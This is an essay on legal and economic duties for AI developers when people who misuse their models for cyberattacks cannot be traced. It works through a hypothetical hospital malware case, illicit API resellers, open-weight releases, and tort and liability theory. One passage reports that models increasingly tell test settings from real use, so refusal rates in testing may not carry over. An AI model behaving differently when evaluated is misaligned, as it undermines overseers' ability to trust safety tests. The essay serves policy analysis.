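# Duties on AI developers when the people who misuse their models cannot be traced

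## When the person who misused an AI model cannot be reached

When one person deliberately harms another, prosecutors can charge the wrongdoer and the victim can sue for damages. Both remedies require a wrongdoer who can be found, brought to court and made to pay. A misuser, meaning a person or group that deliberately uses an AI model to harm others, may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, and then neither remedy is much use. Legislators and legal scholars have therefore asked what duties the developer should have instead, where the developer is the company or group that trains a model and releases it or offers access to it. Their answers are mostly of three kinds: liability for the harm that results, rules that require particular safeguards, and rules that require the developer to plan for risk and manage it. How much any of these achieves depends on what else is lost when the misuser cannot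 be reached, which often includes the evidence.

### The hospital case

In a hypothetical case, an attacker uses an AI model to build malware, infects a hospital group's network with it and shuts the group down, causing a loss of $200 million. Nobody at the model's developer knew of the plan. The attacker could have obtained the model in three ways, each of which leaves the developer with different evidence.

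In the false-identity version, the attacker opens an account under an invented name and uses a hosted model, which stays on the provider's computers so that the provider can log and block its use. Here the developer is also the provider. It has the account record, the payment trail, the network addresses and, for as long as it keeps its logs, every request and all the code the model returned. Investigators can compare that code with the malware on the hospital's machines. If the two match, they can show which model, and so which developer, contributed to the harm (source attribution), even though they don't have the attacker's real name. The logs can also be evidence against the developer, because they show whether its filters flagged the account and whether anyone acted on the warning.

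Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The findings give an idea of how much a host can see. Of these accounts, 67.3% had used AI to write malware, and 6.5% had used it to help them move around inside networks they had already broken into. Anthropic also rated the people behind the accounts by risk, and the share rated medium or high rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. These figures cover only the accounts that Anthropic caught, and closing an account does not reveal who was behind it.

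In the reseller version, the attacker buys access from an illicit reseller abroad, who passes customers' requests through accounts or keys he controls. A key is a code that lets software use a hosted model, and the security company Sophos (2026) documented criminals selling brokered keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. The developer still receives the requests, so it can log them and may be able to match its model's output to the malware. But the account belongs to the reseller or to a legitimate firm whose key was stolen, and the attacker's requests are mixed with those of the reseller's other customers. The reseller holds any record that links a request to a person, and he has little reason to keep it and even less reason to share it.

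In the open-weight version, the attacker downloads a model whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run beyond the developer's sight. The developer has records from before the release of what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead, but almost nothing from afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written partly by employees of Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models, acknowledges that developers cannot monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source once the weights are out. Users can also strip out any built-in marks that would label the output as a model's work. Unless the hospital's investigators recover the attacker's own tools, they may never learn which model wrote the malware. The developer can also do little about the next attack, because it cannot recall a download the way it could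 close a false account. Running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, however, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

### Unknown, out of reach or unable to pay

Investigators may never identify the attacker. The hospital group then cannot sue him, and it has no confession or seized laptop, which might have been the only proof of which model he used.

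Sometimes investigators identify the misuser, but he lives in a country that will not extradite him. Governments can still impose sanctions on him and ask banks and exchanges to freeze his money, but no court can try him in person and no police force can search his machines. For legal purposes, a misuser is untraceable if nobody identifies him, or if somebody does but nobody can sue or prosecute him.

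A third possibility is that the police arrest the attacker at home and find that he has little more than a car and some debts. The police have his laptop as evidence and a court can send him to prison, but he cannot pay the hospital the $200 million. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, a term that also covers people too far away to be made to pay. He can be traced, but the hospital is in the same financial position as if he could not.

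How someone got access to the model does not determine which of these cases applies. Police sometimes identify the person behind a false account, and a government may name the group behind an attack even though nobody outside that group knows what software it used.

### What happened in 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre described both the reseller route and the open-weight route in a November 2026 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents to break into a network and was designed for testing one's own defences. The agency attributed the attackers' falling costs largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with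 "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the most prominent of the frameworks.

AI played a direct but limited part in these attacks, making them faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the agency also said that none of the weaknesses was new, that a typical attacker could already get everything the tools provided, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. These findings make it harder to hold a developer responsible. In the hospital case, the developer would answer that the attacker could have managed without its model and that the hospital should have fixed its systems.

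The FBI has named a culprit in the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but that culprit cannot be reached. Hackers took about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026, and two days later the FBI declared North Korea responsible, in a statement quoted in Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea denies the charge, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), and Binance has said that it is repaying its customers itself. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that about $3 billion was frozen within days. The rest had passed through so many wallets that a former deputy director of the FBI thought further recovery would be incredibly difficult. The attackers' software had also destroyed its own traces as it ran.

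Binance's statement on the theft, quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques. On 20 October the attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools to help them get into two more engineers' computers. The other steps were old techniques, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious download and stolen credentials. "None of it required a model," the security executive Ori Segal said of them in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The theft is good evidence that naming a culprit may bring neither a trial nor full repayment, but it is weak evidence that a developer's model equipped the attackers. A duty on developers to keep criminals from misusing their models would probably have done little to prevent it.

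Culprits who cannot be reached are common, at least among the gravest cases. The head of the UK's cyber agency said in a speech that it was handling four nationally significant incidents a week and that most of them now led back to hostile foreign governments, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). It is harder to say how many involved an AI model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, found growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks, including attacks by groups associated with states, but they drew it from the security analyses of AI companies. Companies can analyse what happens on their own services, but attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers are mostly absent from such evidence, so misuse of open-weight models probably looks rarer than it is.

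Downloadable models are only months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag in cyber skills is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the best open-weight model in this area, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, a duty that works only on hosted models delays attackers' unsupervised access to a given skill by about half a year.

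### Three kinds of duty

The three kinds of duty differ in when they shift the burden to someone who can still be reached and in what proof they require, whatever the economic case for shifting it.

Outcome-based liability requires a developer to pay for harm after it has happened. Only some forms require the victim to show that the developer was at fault. In the hospital case, the group sues the developer to recover its $200 million, and a court decides whether the developer's conduct or its model was sufficiently to blame. The group has logs to use as evidence in the false-identity version, but in the open-weight version it may not know which developer to sue.

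A design mandate is a rule that requires a particular safeguard or feature. In the hospital case, the law might have required the developer to verify every customer's identity, and a regulator could have fined it for failing to do so even if no hospital had closed. Such a check might have stopped the attacker who used an invented name. But it would cover a reseller's customers only if the reseller also checked them, and it would not stop an attacker who already had the model on their own machine.

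Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan, follow it and let it be checked. In the hospital case, the developer would have had to consider beforehand how its model might help someone write such malware, decide what to do about it, and then do it. Whether the model was open-weight or hosted, an inspector could find from the developer's own files that it had broken these rules, without learning who attacked the hospital.

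### Means and ends, narrow and broad

Regulators of older dangerous industries have faced similar choices. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 study by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, examines how to write rules against rare and catastrophic accidents. The study's sponsors had asked the committee to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" regulation. The committee found that people used both labels inconsistently, so it asked instead whether a rule requires firms to use a particular means or achieve a particular end, and whether it targets one component of the problem ("micro") or the problem as a whole ("macro").

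Duties on AI developers can be narrow or broad, and can concern means or ends, just as rules for a gas pipeline can. A rule that fixes the thickness of the steel is narrow and concerns means, while a rule that the pipe must survive a certain pressure is equally narrow but concerns an end. A duty to run a programme for finding and repairing weak points is broad and concerns means. Making the operator pay for whatever an explosion destroys is broad and concerns an end.

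| | The rule sets the means | The rule sets the end |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: one link in the chain | Design mandate (verify each customer's identity) | Performance standard (refuse a set share of malware requests) |
| Broad: the danger as a whole | Management-based regulation (analyse, plan, follow the plan, submit to checks) | Outcome-based liability (pay for the hospital's loss) |

Writers often call a design mandate "means-based regulation", but a duty to plan also prescribes means. In the grid, the two differ in breadth.

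The fourth box is a performance standard, such as a law requiring a model to refuse 99% of the requests for malware in an official test. Like liability, it fixes a result and leaves the method to the developer, who may train the model differently, add a filter or do both. Like a design mandate, it applies before any harm occurs and covers only one link in the chain, so a developer can comply in full while attacks continue to shut hospitals. If each request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from refusals, which raises the probability, while a host that closes accounts after the tenth refusal lowers it.

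An inspector can measure a refusal rate without finding a misuser or a victim. But Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish test settings from real use more often than they used to, so a high refusal rate in testing may not carry over to real use. With an open-weight model, the score also applies only to the model as it was released. The attacker in the hospital case may be running a copy that he has since retrained to refuse less.

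## Why the law shifts responsibility to a supplier: the economic case

Each of these duties burdens a developer because of what somebody else did. Economists who study accident law usually justify this by looking at what the wrongdoer stands to lose.

### What an attacker expects to pay

A person who harms others by h dollars can lose no more in a lawsuit than he owns, w. He loses even that only if someone identifies him and a court can reach him, which happens with some probability p. What he expects to pay is therefore

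p × min(h, w),

where min(h, w) is the smaller of the harm and his assets. Damages deter fully only when this equals h. In the hospital case, suppose the attacker has $20,000 and a one-in-ten chance of ending up in court. He expects to pay $2,000 for a $200 million loss, so damages will not stop him if the attack is worth more to him than that.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled accidents caused by people whose assets are worth less than the harm they do. Such people take too little care because they can lose no more than they own. Firms can be in the same position. Later writers often conflated this problem with that of the wrongdoer who is never caught. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the two, calling the first injurer "judgment proof" and the second a "disappearing defendant".

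Larger awards can restore deterrence when an attacker is unlikely to end up in court, but not when he can't pay. Suppose the attacker could choose a milder attack that costs the hospital $100 million instead of $200 million. If he is very rich but has only a one-in-ten chance of ending up in court, the milder attack saves him $10 million in expected damages, and a court could restore the full incentive by multiplying damages by ten. If he is certain to end up in court but owns only $20,000, he loses $20,000 whichever attack he chooses, however much the court multiplies damages.

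Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, doubt that adding the threat of prison would sufficiently deter people who write malicious code. When an attacker is unlikely to be caught and the losses are huge, a workable sentence often cannot be long enough to deter him. Juries may also resist very long terms for non-violent crimes, and an attacker who already faces the maximum has no reason to limit the damage.

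### When a supplier should answer for it

Lichtman and Posner wanted internet providers to bear some responsibility for the viruses and worms that their subscribers spread. They say such a rule is unnecessary when the wrongdoer is easy to identify, has enough money to pay, and can cheaply make a contract with the supplier, because the two will then divide the precautions sensibly whichever of them is liable. A delivery driver who had to pay for his own accidents would demand higher wages or an indemnity, so his employer would bear the cost anyway. But if witnesses see a Federal Express van and not its driver, and the company is not liable, nobody pays, and the company and driver together have too little reason to be careful.

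When the wrongdoer cannot be traced, there are two possible reasons to make the supplier liable. Liability gives a supplier with some control over the wrongdoer a reason to use it. Even a supplier with no control must count the harm as a cost, so it raises its price and supplies less. Lichtman and Posner rely mostly on the first reason. An internet provider can compare a subscriber's traffic with his usual pattern, keep records for investigators, or slow down a connection that is suddenly sending identical code to thousands of people. But control alone does not justify liability. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring who calls whom, but the loss of privacy and the interference with ordinary calls would probably do more harm than the crank calls.

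The host of an AI model is in much the same position as an internet provider. The developer of an open-weight model, however, will say that it has no control once the weights are out. Lichtman and Posner would be suspicious of that defence, because they think courts should be slow to excuse a party whose own choice of technology or corporate structure left it unable to see or stop wrongdoing. Otherwise firms would profit from making themselves unable to detect it. On this argument, the developer of an open-weight model had control when it decided to release the weights. That does not show the release was wrong, since an open release may have benefits that other ways of giving up control lack.

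The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman used the word "gatekeeper" for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. In *Gatekeepers* (1986) he argued that making them liable tends to work under four conditions:

- Practicable penalties cannot deter the misconduct, and it is serious.
- Gatekeepers lack enough private incentive to prevent it.
- They can prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer's preferences and alternatives.
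- Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

The hospital case clearly meets the condition about penalties, and it probably also meets the one about private incentives. Spier and Van Loo (2025) give the reason in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, which discusses online platforms such as Facebook and Amazon. A platform has some commercial reason to protect its own users, because it may lose them if they come to harm. It has much less reason to protect what they call involuntary bystanders, who suffer whether or not they use the platform, and it may even earn money from the people who hurt them. Spier and Van Loo consider the case for liability strongest when the victims are bystanders of this kind. The hospital is one, because it could be harmed without ever having been the developer's customer.

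Kraakman's condition about alternatives is the hardest to meet. If one host refuses an attacker, he can try another host, a reseller, or a downloadable model a few months behind the frontier. The refusal may then only delay him or leave him with a weaker tool. Detecting misuse at reasonable cost is plausible only for a hosted model.

### Paying what the wrongdoer cannot

These arguments do not settle how much of the loss the supplier should bear. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, give the standard answer, with guns as their main example. In their model many manufacturers compete to sell a dangerous product. Each unit has a probability π(x, y) of injuring a third party, which falls as the manufacturer spends more on safety (x) and as the user takes more care (y). An injury costs the victim h. If P(z) is what the zth unit is worth to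 its buyer, then the value to society of selling q units is

S = ∫₀^q [P(z) − π(x, y)h − x − y] dz.

The product's net benefit to society is its value to buyers minus the expected injuries, the spending on safety and the effort of being careful. The manufacturers can pay any damages, but the users may not be able to.

Under Proposition 1, if users can pay in full for the harm they cause, making them alone liable gives the best possible result. They take proper care, buy the right amount, and are willing to pay extra for a safer product because it reduces their liability.

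Proposition 2 covers users whose wealth is less than the harm. The best rule that ignores fault is then residual liability, under which the user pays for the harm up to his full wealth, min(h, w), and the manufacturer pays the rest. Suppose a product has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100,000 of harm, an expected harm of $100 a unit, and the user has $20,000. He expects to pay $20 in damages, and the manufacturer expects to pay $80, which it adds to the price. The buyer therefore bears the full $100 through the price and his own liability, so he buys the right amount, and manufacturers compete to reduce the expected harm wherever prevention costs less than the harm it avoids. The user still takes less care than he should, and no rule in the model can correct that.

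An untraceable misuser may be rich. Hay and Spier state in footnote 11 that similar results hold for wealthy users who are unlikely to be held responsible. They add that the framework also fits intentional crimes, though they leave open how to count the criminal's satisfaction. For this purpose, an attacker who will never be identified is the same as one with no assets, so the supplier's share becomes the whole loss.

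The footnote covers cases in which the victim can identify the product but not the person who misused it. The formal analysis assumes that victims collect compensation automatically and ignores the costs of the legal system, so it does not cover a hospital that cannot tell which AI model wrote the malware.

### When a higher price drives away the wrong people

Residual liability works partly by raising the product's price, and every buyer pays the same price. Hay and Spier therefore consider a market with two groups of users, one harmful and one safe, that the seller cannot tell apart. To isolate the effect of price, they assume that nobody can make the product safer and that users have no money to pay damages.

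Let h₁ be the expected harm per unit from the harmful group and h₂ that from the safe group. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts the two groups buy at a given price, and D₁′ and D₂′ the rates at which those amounts change as the price changes. Then

average harm = (h₁D₁ + h₂D₂) / (D₁ + D₂)

marginal harm = (h₁D₁′ + h₂D₂′) / (D₁′ + D₂′).

A liable manufacturer has to charge for the average harm, but the price ought to reflect the marginal harm, which is the harm done by buyers who would join or leave if the price changed. Suppose 10 of a service's 1,000 subscribers each cause $300 of expected harm, so the average is $3 per subscriber. If a small price rise would drive away only harmless subscribers, the marginal harm is zero, and charging the extra $3 loses those subscribers without reducing harm.

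Under residual liability, the market stays too large if harmful users are more sensitive to price than safe users, and shrinks too far if they are less sensitive (Proposition 3). Residual liability is still better than user-only liability in the first case, but in the second, either rule may be better (Proposition 4).

Hay and Spier's numerical example shows how bad the second case can be. A product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 people, 99 cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If only users are liable, the price is $10 and everybody buys. The total gain per 100 people is 99 × $2.99 plus one cent for the harmful buyer, or $296.02. Under residual liability, the manufacturer must recover an average of $3 in damages per unit, so the price would be $13, a cent more than the safe buyers will pay. Only the harmful buyer remains, so the price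 rises to $310. He still buys, but the total gain falls to one cent.

Misuse of AI probably resembles this example more than the opposite one. A student may cancel a subscription if the price rises by a few dollars, but someone planning to extort a hospital will not. The UK cyber agency's remarks about cheap open models and illegal resellers suggest that attackers compare prices when choosing a source, but a higher price sends them to another supplier rather than making them give up. Hay and Spier also show that, for a given average harm, holding only users liable becomes relatively better as more of the harm comes from the group that cares less about price.

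But the result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can make the product safer. Suppose that spending an extra $2 per unit on safety would prevent the harm entirely. Under residual liability, manufacturers would spend it, the price would be $12 and everybody would buy, so the total gain would be $396.02. If only the penniless users were liable, nobody would pay for the safety feature and the gain would stay at $296.02. The argument for making AI developers liable is therefore much stronger where they can add effective safeguards than where they can only charge more.

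When a model is free to download, its price stays at zero however much the developer expects to pay in damages, so liability cannot discourage any user, harmful or safe, by raising the price. The developer can cover the expected damages from other income, start charging, or keep the weights to itself. If it covers them from a paid hosting service, that service's customers pay for the harm other people do with the downloads. If it does not release the model, every safe user loses it, much as the safe buyers lost the product in the example. Liability can still affect which safeguards the developer builds in before release, but users can remove many of them, which reduces the harm prevented by each dollar spent on them.

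Hay and Spier consider a tax equal to the marginal harm as an alternative. It could correct the quantity sold, but by itself it would give manufacturers no reason to design a safer product. A per-unit tax also requires a count of units, which nobody has for an AI model that users copy among themselves. Hay and Spier's economic model also doesn't determine where liability should end along the chain of suppliers. They ask whether the suppliers of the fertiliser, diesel fuel and rented truck used in the Oklahoma City bombing should all have been liable. The hospital's attacker might likewise have used an AI model, someone else's attack framework and rented servers.

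### Liability that depends on reaching the wrongdoer

A different version of residual liability comes from defamation law, where anonymous wrongdoers have long been common. Perry and Zarsky (2015), in *Who Should Be Liable for Online Anonymous Defamation?*, compare the rules of several jurisdictions. American law mostly protects the website and helps the victim unmask the speaker. Israeli law allows some claims against the website but gives victims no procedure for finding the speaker. European law often allows both, which Perry and Zarsky think adds the cost of monitoring to the cost of pursuing individuals. They propose "residual indirect liability", under which the speaker alone is liable unless he cannot reasonably be reached, in which case the website is liable.

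Perry and Zarsky found something close to this in section 5 of the UK's Defamation Act 2013. A website operator has a defence if it did not post the statement, but it loses the defence if the victim could not identify the speaker well enough to sue, sent the operator a notice of complaint, and got no proper response. A proper response means passing on the speaker's contact details or taking the statement down. Perry and Zarsky expect operators to find it cheaper to collect users' details or remove statements on notice than to monitor everything users write.

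Perry and Zarsky's rule differs from Hay and Spier's once the attacker is identified. Suppose the police find him with $20,000. The developer owes the hospital the remaining $199.98 million under Hay and Spier's rule, but nothing under Perry and Zarsky's, because the hospital can sue the attacker. Perry and Zarsky acknowledge this gap but think it minor for defamation, where the speaker can usually afford the damages. They suggest extending the website's liability in settings where the wrongdoer normally cannot, which would include attacks on hospitals.

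A rule based on reachability would still give the host of a model a strong reason to check who its customers are, since a verified name would end its liability. It would give open-weight developers no such reason, because they cannot supply a name however careful they are. The notice procedure would also work poorly for malware. A defamatory post keeps doing harm until someone removes it, so a prompt response helps a lot. The hospital learns about the malware when its systems stop, so notice might at best prevent the next attack from the same account.

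### What a developer would spend on the hospital's safety

Suppose a safeguard would cost the developer $1.5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of the $200 million attack from 1% to 0.2%. The hospital's expected loss would fall from $2 million a year to $0.4 million. That saving of $1.6 million is slightly more than the safeguard's cost, so the safeguard is worth having.

A developer that always had to pay for the attack would install the safeguard. But suppose investigators identify the model only a quarter of the time. The developer's expected liability is then $0.5 million without the safeguard and $0.1 million with it. The safeguard costs $1.5 million and saves the developer only $0.4 million, so the developer doesn't install it.

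| Yearly expected cost | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's loss | $2.0m | $0.4m | $1.6m |
| Developer's damages, model always identified | $2.0m | $0.4m | $1.6m |
| Developer's damages, model identified 1 time in 4 | $0.5m | $0.1m | $0.4m |
| The same, with damages multiplied by four | $2.0m | $0.4m | $1.6m |
| $8m fine for lacking the safeguard, audit 1 year in 5 | $1.6m | $0 | $1.6m |

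Multiplying damages by four, from $200 million to $800 million, exactly offsets the three cases in four where the developer escapes liability. Spier and Van Loo recommend damages above the victim's loss where gaps in the evidence keep victims from suing. They cite the economists Polinsky and Shavell, who justify punitive damages by the chance that injurers escape liability.

The multiplier has to match a probability that nobody can observe directly. If the true chance of identifying the model is one in five, the safeguard saves the developer only $1.28 million under fourfold damages, so the developer skips it. If the chance is one in two, the developer would spend up to $3.2 million to prevent $1.6 million of expected loss. The developer also has to be able to pay, or the judgment-proof problem recurs with the developer itself. If it has only $300 million, an $800 million award costs it $300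 million, and the safeguard saves it only $0.6 million a year.

The developer can also influence the chance of identification. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that requiring proof of which model an attacker used rewards the riskier form of release, which leaves no logs. On the figures above, a developer without the safeguard saves $1.5 million a year by moving from certain identification to a one-in-four chance, and the hospital is no safer. A multiplier that rose as identification became harder would remove that reward, but a single multiplier for every developer would not.

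A regulator can fine a developer for lacking a safeguard without identifying the attacker or the model used. Suppose the safeguard costs $1.5 million. If the regulator audits the developer one year in five and the fine is $8 million, installing the safeguard saves the developer an expected $1.6 million in fines, so it is worth installing. Any fine above $7.5 million would be enough at that audit rate, as would any fine above $3 million with audits every second year. But the regulator must know that the safeguard is worth requiring. If it cuts the chance of an attack only to 0.5%, it prevents $1 million in expected harm, $0.5 million less than it costs, and the developer still has to install it.

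If attackers can switch to other models, both liability and fines can lead a developer to adopt a safeguard that costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose that half of the attacks the $1.5 million safeguard blocks would go ahead with a rival's model. Society then saves only $0.8 million. A developer that would otherwise pay for every attack still saves $1.6 million, because the rival becomes liable for the attacks that move to its model.

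### Benefits the developer does not collect

The calculation so far includes only the safeguard's cost to the developer, but the safeguard may also block people with good reasons for asking. The margin in the example is $100,000 a year, so if legitimate users lose more than that, the safeguard does more harm than good. A developer liable for the hospital's entire loss would install it anyway, because the developer does not bear the users' loss.

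This is a small instance of a general objection to supplier liability. Lichtman and Posner quote the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani, who argued in 2002 that internet providers "do not capture the full value of the conduct they are entrusted with policing" and will therefore exclude too many people. Ramakrishnan thinks the objection is especially strong for general-purpose AI models, which benefit many people who pay the developer nothing. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A developer that had to pay for every such theft, whether or not it had been careless, would have reason to make its model less useful for teaching programming.

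The usual reply is that liability should address the harm, while a separate subsidy supports the benefit. Lichtman and Posner note that a busy restaurant brings customers to neighbouring shops, yet nobody suggests that the city should relax the health code as a reward. They would use a tax break or other subsidy to keep internet subscribers who might otherwise cancel. Shavell defended the same combination of strict liability and subsidies in 2018. Gabriel Weil applied it to AI in 2024, proposing grants, tax credits and prizes for the forms of development that benefit outsiders.

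Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy targets the wrong decision. Spier and Van Loo's arithmetic for platforms helps show why. Suppose that some content is worth 15 to users, earns the platform 30 and harms other people by 40. Its total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm, so it should stay up. But a platform liable for the full 40 loses 10 by hosting the content, so it takes it down. A large grant doesn't change that, because the platform keeps the grant whether or not it hosts the content, and still saves 10 by removing it. Only a subsidy tied to this kind of content would help, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature will create one for each useful thing an AI model can do, or that anyone could administer such subsidies.

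Spier and Van Loo would instead adjust the damages. If the platform owes only the net harm, 40 − 15 = 25, it gains 5 by hosting the content and leaves it up. If it earned 10 from the content instead of 30, it would lose 15 by hosting it and would take it down, which is the right outcome because total benefits of 25 would be less than the harm of 40. This rule gives the platform the right incentive, but a court would have to estimate what the content was worth to users, and a victim that lost 40 would recover only 25. The hospital could reasonably object to bearing the other 15 because other people learned programming from the content.

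The objection is strongest against making developers pay for all misuse regardless of fault. Ramakrishnan, who favours liability for carelessness, uses it for that purpose. It is weaker against a duty to install a safeguard that rarely gets in the way of legitimate users. How far liability would discourage useful work is partly an empirical question. Spier and Van Loo cite a study by Viscusi and Moore, in which manufacturers' research spending rose with liability risk when that risk was low to moderate, and fell when it was high. Manufacturers of ordinary products may not be a good guide to AI developers, but the finding is evidence against assuming that any liability at all would stifle them.

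### Choosing between liability and regulation

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer may escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

AI developers know more than a regulator about their models and what a safeguard would cost. This generally favours making them liable, because liability leaves the choice of safeguard to them. Their advantage is smaller for facts about potential victims, such as how well hospitals defend their networks.

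A developer's limited ability to pay is a reason to use liability for moderate losses and regulation for catastrophic ones. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Even if the developer is liable regardless of fault, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

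Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation, because courts become involved only after harm has occurred, while a regulator also has to inspect firms that would never have caused any. But litigation is expensive once it begins. According to the studies that Spier and Van Loo review, victims typically receive less than half of what defendants pay.

The possibility that a developer will escape suit favours regulation, and it is the factor that a missing misuser affects most. It also varies greatly between hosts and open-weight developers. Shavell concluded that liability and regulation often work best together, as they could in the hospital example. When investigators identify the model one time in four, ordinary damages give the developer $0.4 million of the $1.5 million incentive it needs. An expected fine of $1.1 million would supply the rest. If audits happen once every five years,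 the actual fine would have to be $5.5 million.

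## Whether a developer owes a duty to victims of criminal misuse

Damages give a developer an incentive only if the hospital can win its lawsuit. In the United States that depends mainly on tort law, which judges develop separately in each state. Courts have so far decided very little about the makers of general-purpose AI models.

The hospital's most obvious claim is negligence. According to Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, a plaintiff must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind courts compensate. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness and was not too remote from it. Lawyers call the second requirement "proximate cause" or "scope of liability".

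The hospital may lose part of its $200 million claim because courts often dismiss claims for lost profits alone. Courts do compensate injury to people and damage to property, along with the financial losses that follow from them, so the hospital would stress its ruined machines and data. A patient's claim for physical harm would be stronger than a claim for a month's lost income. Choi notes that a minority of courts are more generous, and that data-breach cases have become an exception.

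The developer might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from suits over what their users post. Choi reports substantial doubt that it covers AI models, because the model generates the output itself.

### When a crime breaks the chain

Judges once tended to hold only the last wrongdoer responsible. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, illustrate this with a train driver who fails to sound his horn at a crossing. A careless motorist then pushes a stationary car onto the track, and the train kills the man inside, who would have escaped if he had heard the horn. Under the older approach, the motorist's carelessness was a "superseding cause", so the train driver was not liable.

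The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US tort law by the American Law Institute, rejects that approach. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Someone else's crime therefore relieves the careless party of liability only if it falls outside those risks.

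Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate this with a badly made car that stalls on a railway line. If a train driver maliciously runs it over, the manufacturer is not liable, just as it would not be liable if a sinkhole swallowed the car, because neither event is among the dangers that made it careless to build a car that stalls. Under the Restatement, the driver's malice matters only because it makes the event so unlikely.

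Suppose the hospital shows that the developer was careless because its model readily wrote malware for anyone who asked. The risk of a malware attack is what made this careless, so the attacker's crime does not break the chain of causation. If the developer's only fault was failing to test whether the model would help with biological weapons, the same attack would fall outside the risk that made the developer careless, and the hospital would lose. In both cases, the hospital has to show what kind of attack it suffered, which it can do without knowing who carried it out.

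In a case about a rescuer, a Colorado appeals court noted that even a deliberate crime does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the foreseeable risks, according to a later opinion published by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024). A closer precedent for an untraceable misuser is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the anthrax letters of 2001. One victim's widow sued in 2003, before anyone had identified the sender. Florida's Supreme Court recognised that those who hold anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The FBI eventually blamed a government scientist, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him.

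### Why a judge may stop the case early

Goldberg and Zipursky think the Restatement describes the law as its drafters would like it to be. Courts generally hold that nobody has a duty to prevent one person from harming another. Section 37 of the Restatement limits that principle to defendants who did nothing to create the risk, so it applies to few cases. On this reading, someone who co-signs a car loan for a friend prone to road rage could be liable to the friend's victims. Courts have often refused to extend liability that far. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), terrorists had turned a manufacturer's fertiliser into a bomb, and a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against the manufacturer on grounds of both duty and proximate cause. Goldberg and Zipursky limit their objection to lawsuits by victims and take no position on whether governments should regulate those who make crimes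 easier.

Judges can dismiss such claims under the Restatement. Comment h to section 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes, recognises that many ordinary activities carry some risk that others will behave badly. A roadside display may distract drivers, and some car buyers will drive irresponsibly. Because these activities are normal and socially accepted, the comment supports having a judge consider the policy consequences before a jury hears the claim. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have a driving licence.

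The developer would compare itself to the car dealer, while the hospital would compare the developer to the laboratory that held the anthrax. The car dealer is the better comparison for selling access to a model that mostly writes emails and ordinary code. The comparison becomes less convincing as a model gets better at attacking networks without help, or if the developer's own filters repeatedly flagged the account. A judge could sensibly rule that developers have no general duty to screen customers but still let the hospital argue that this developer ignored its own warnings.

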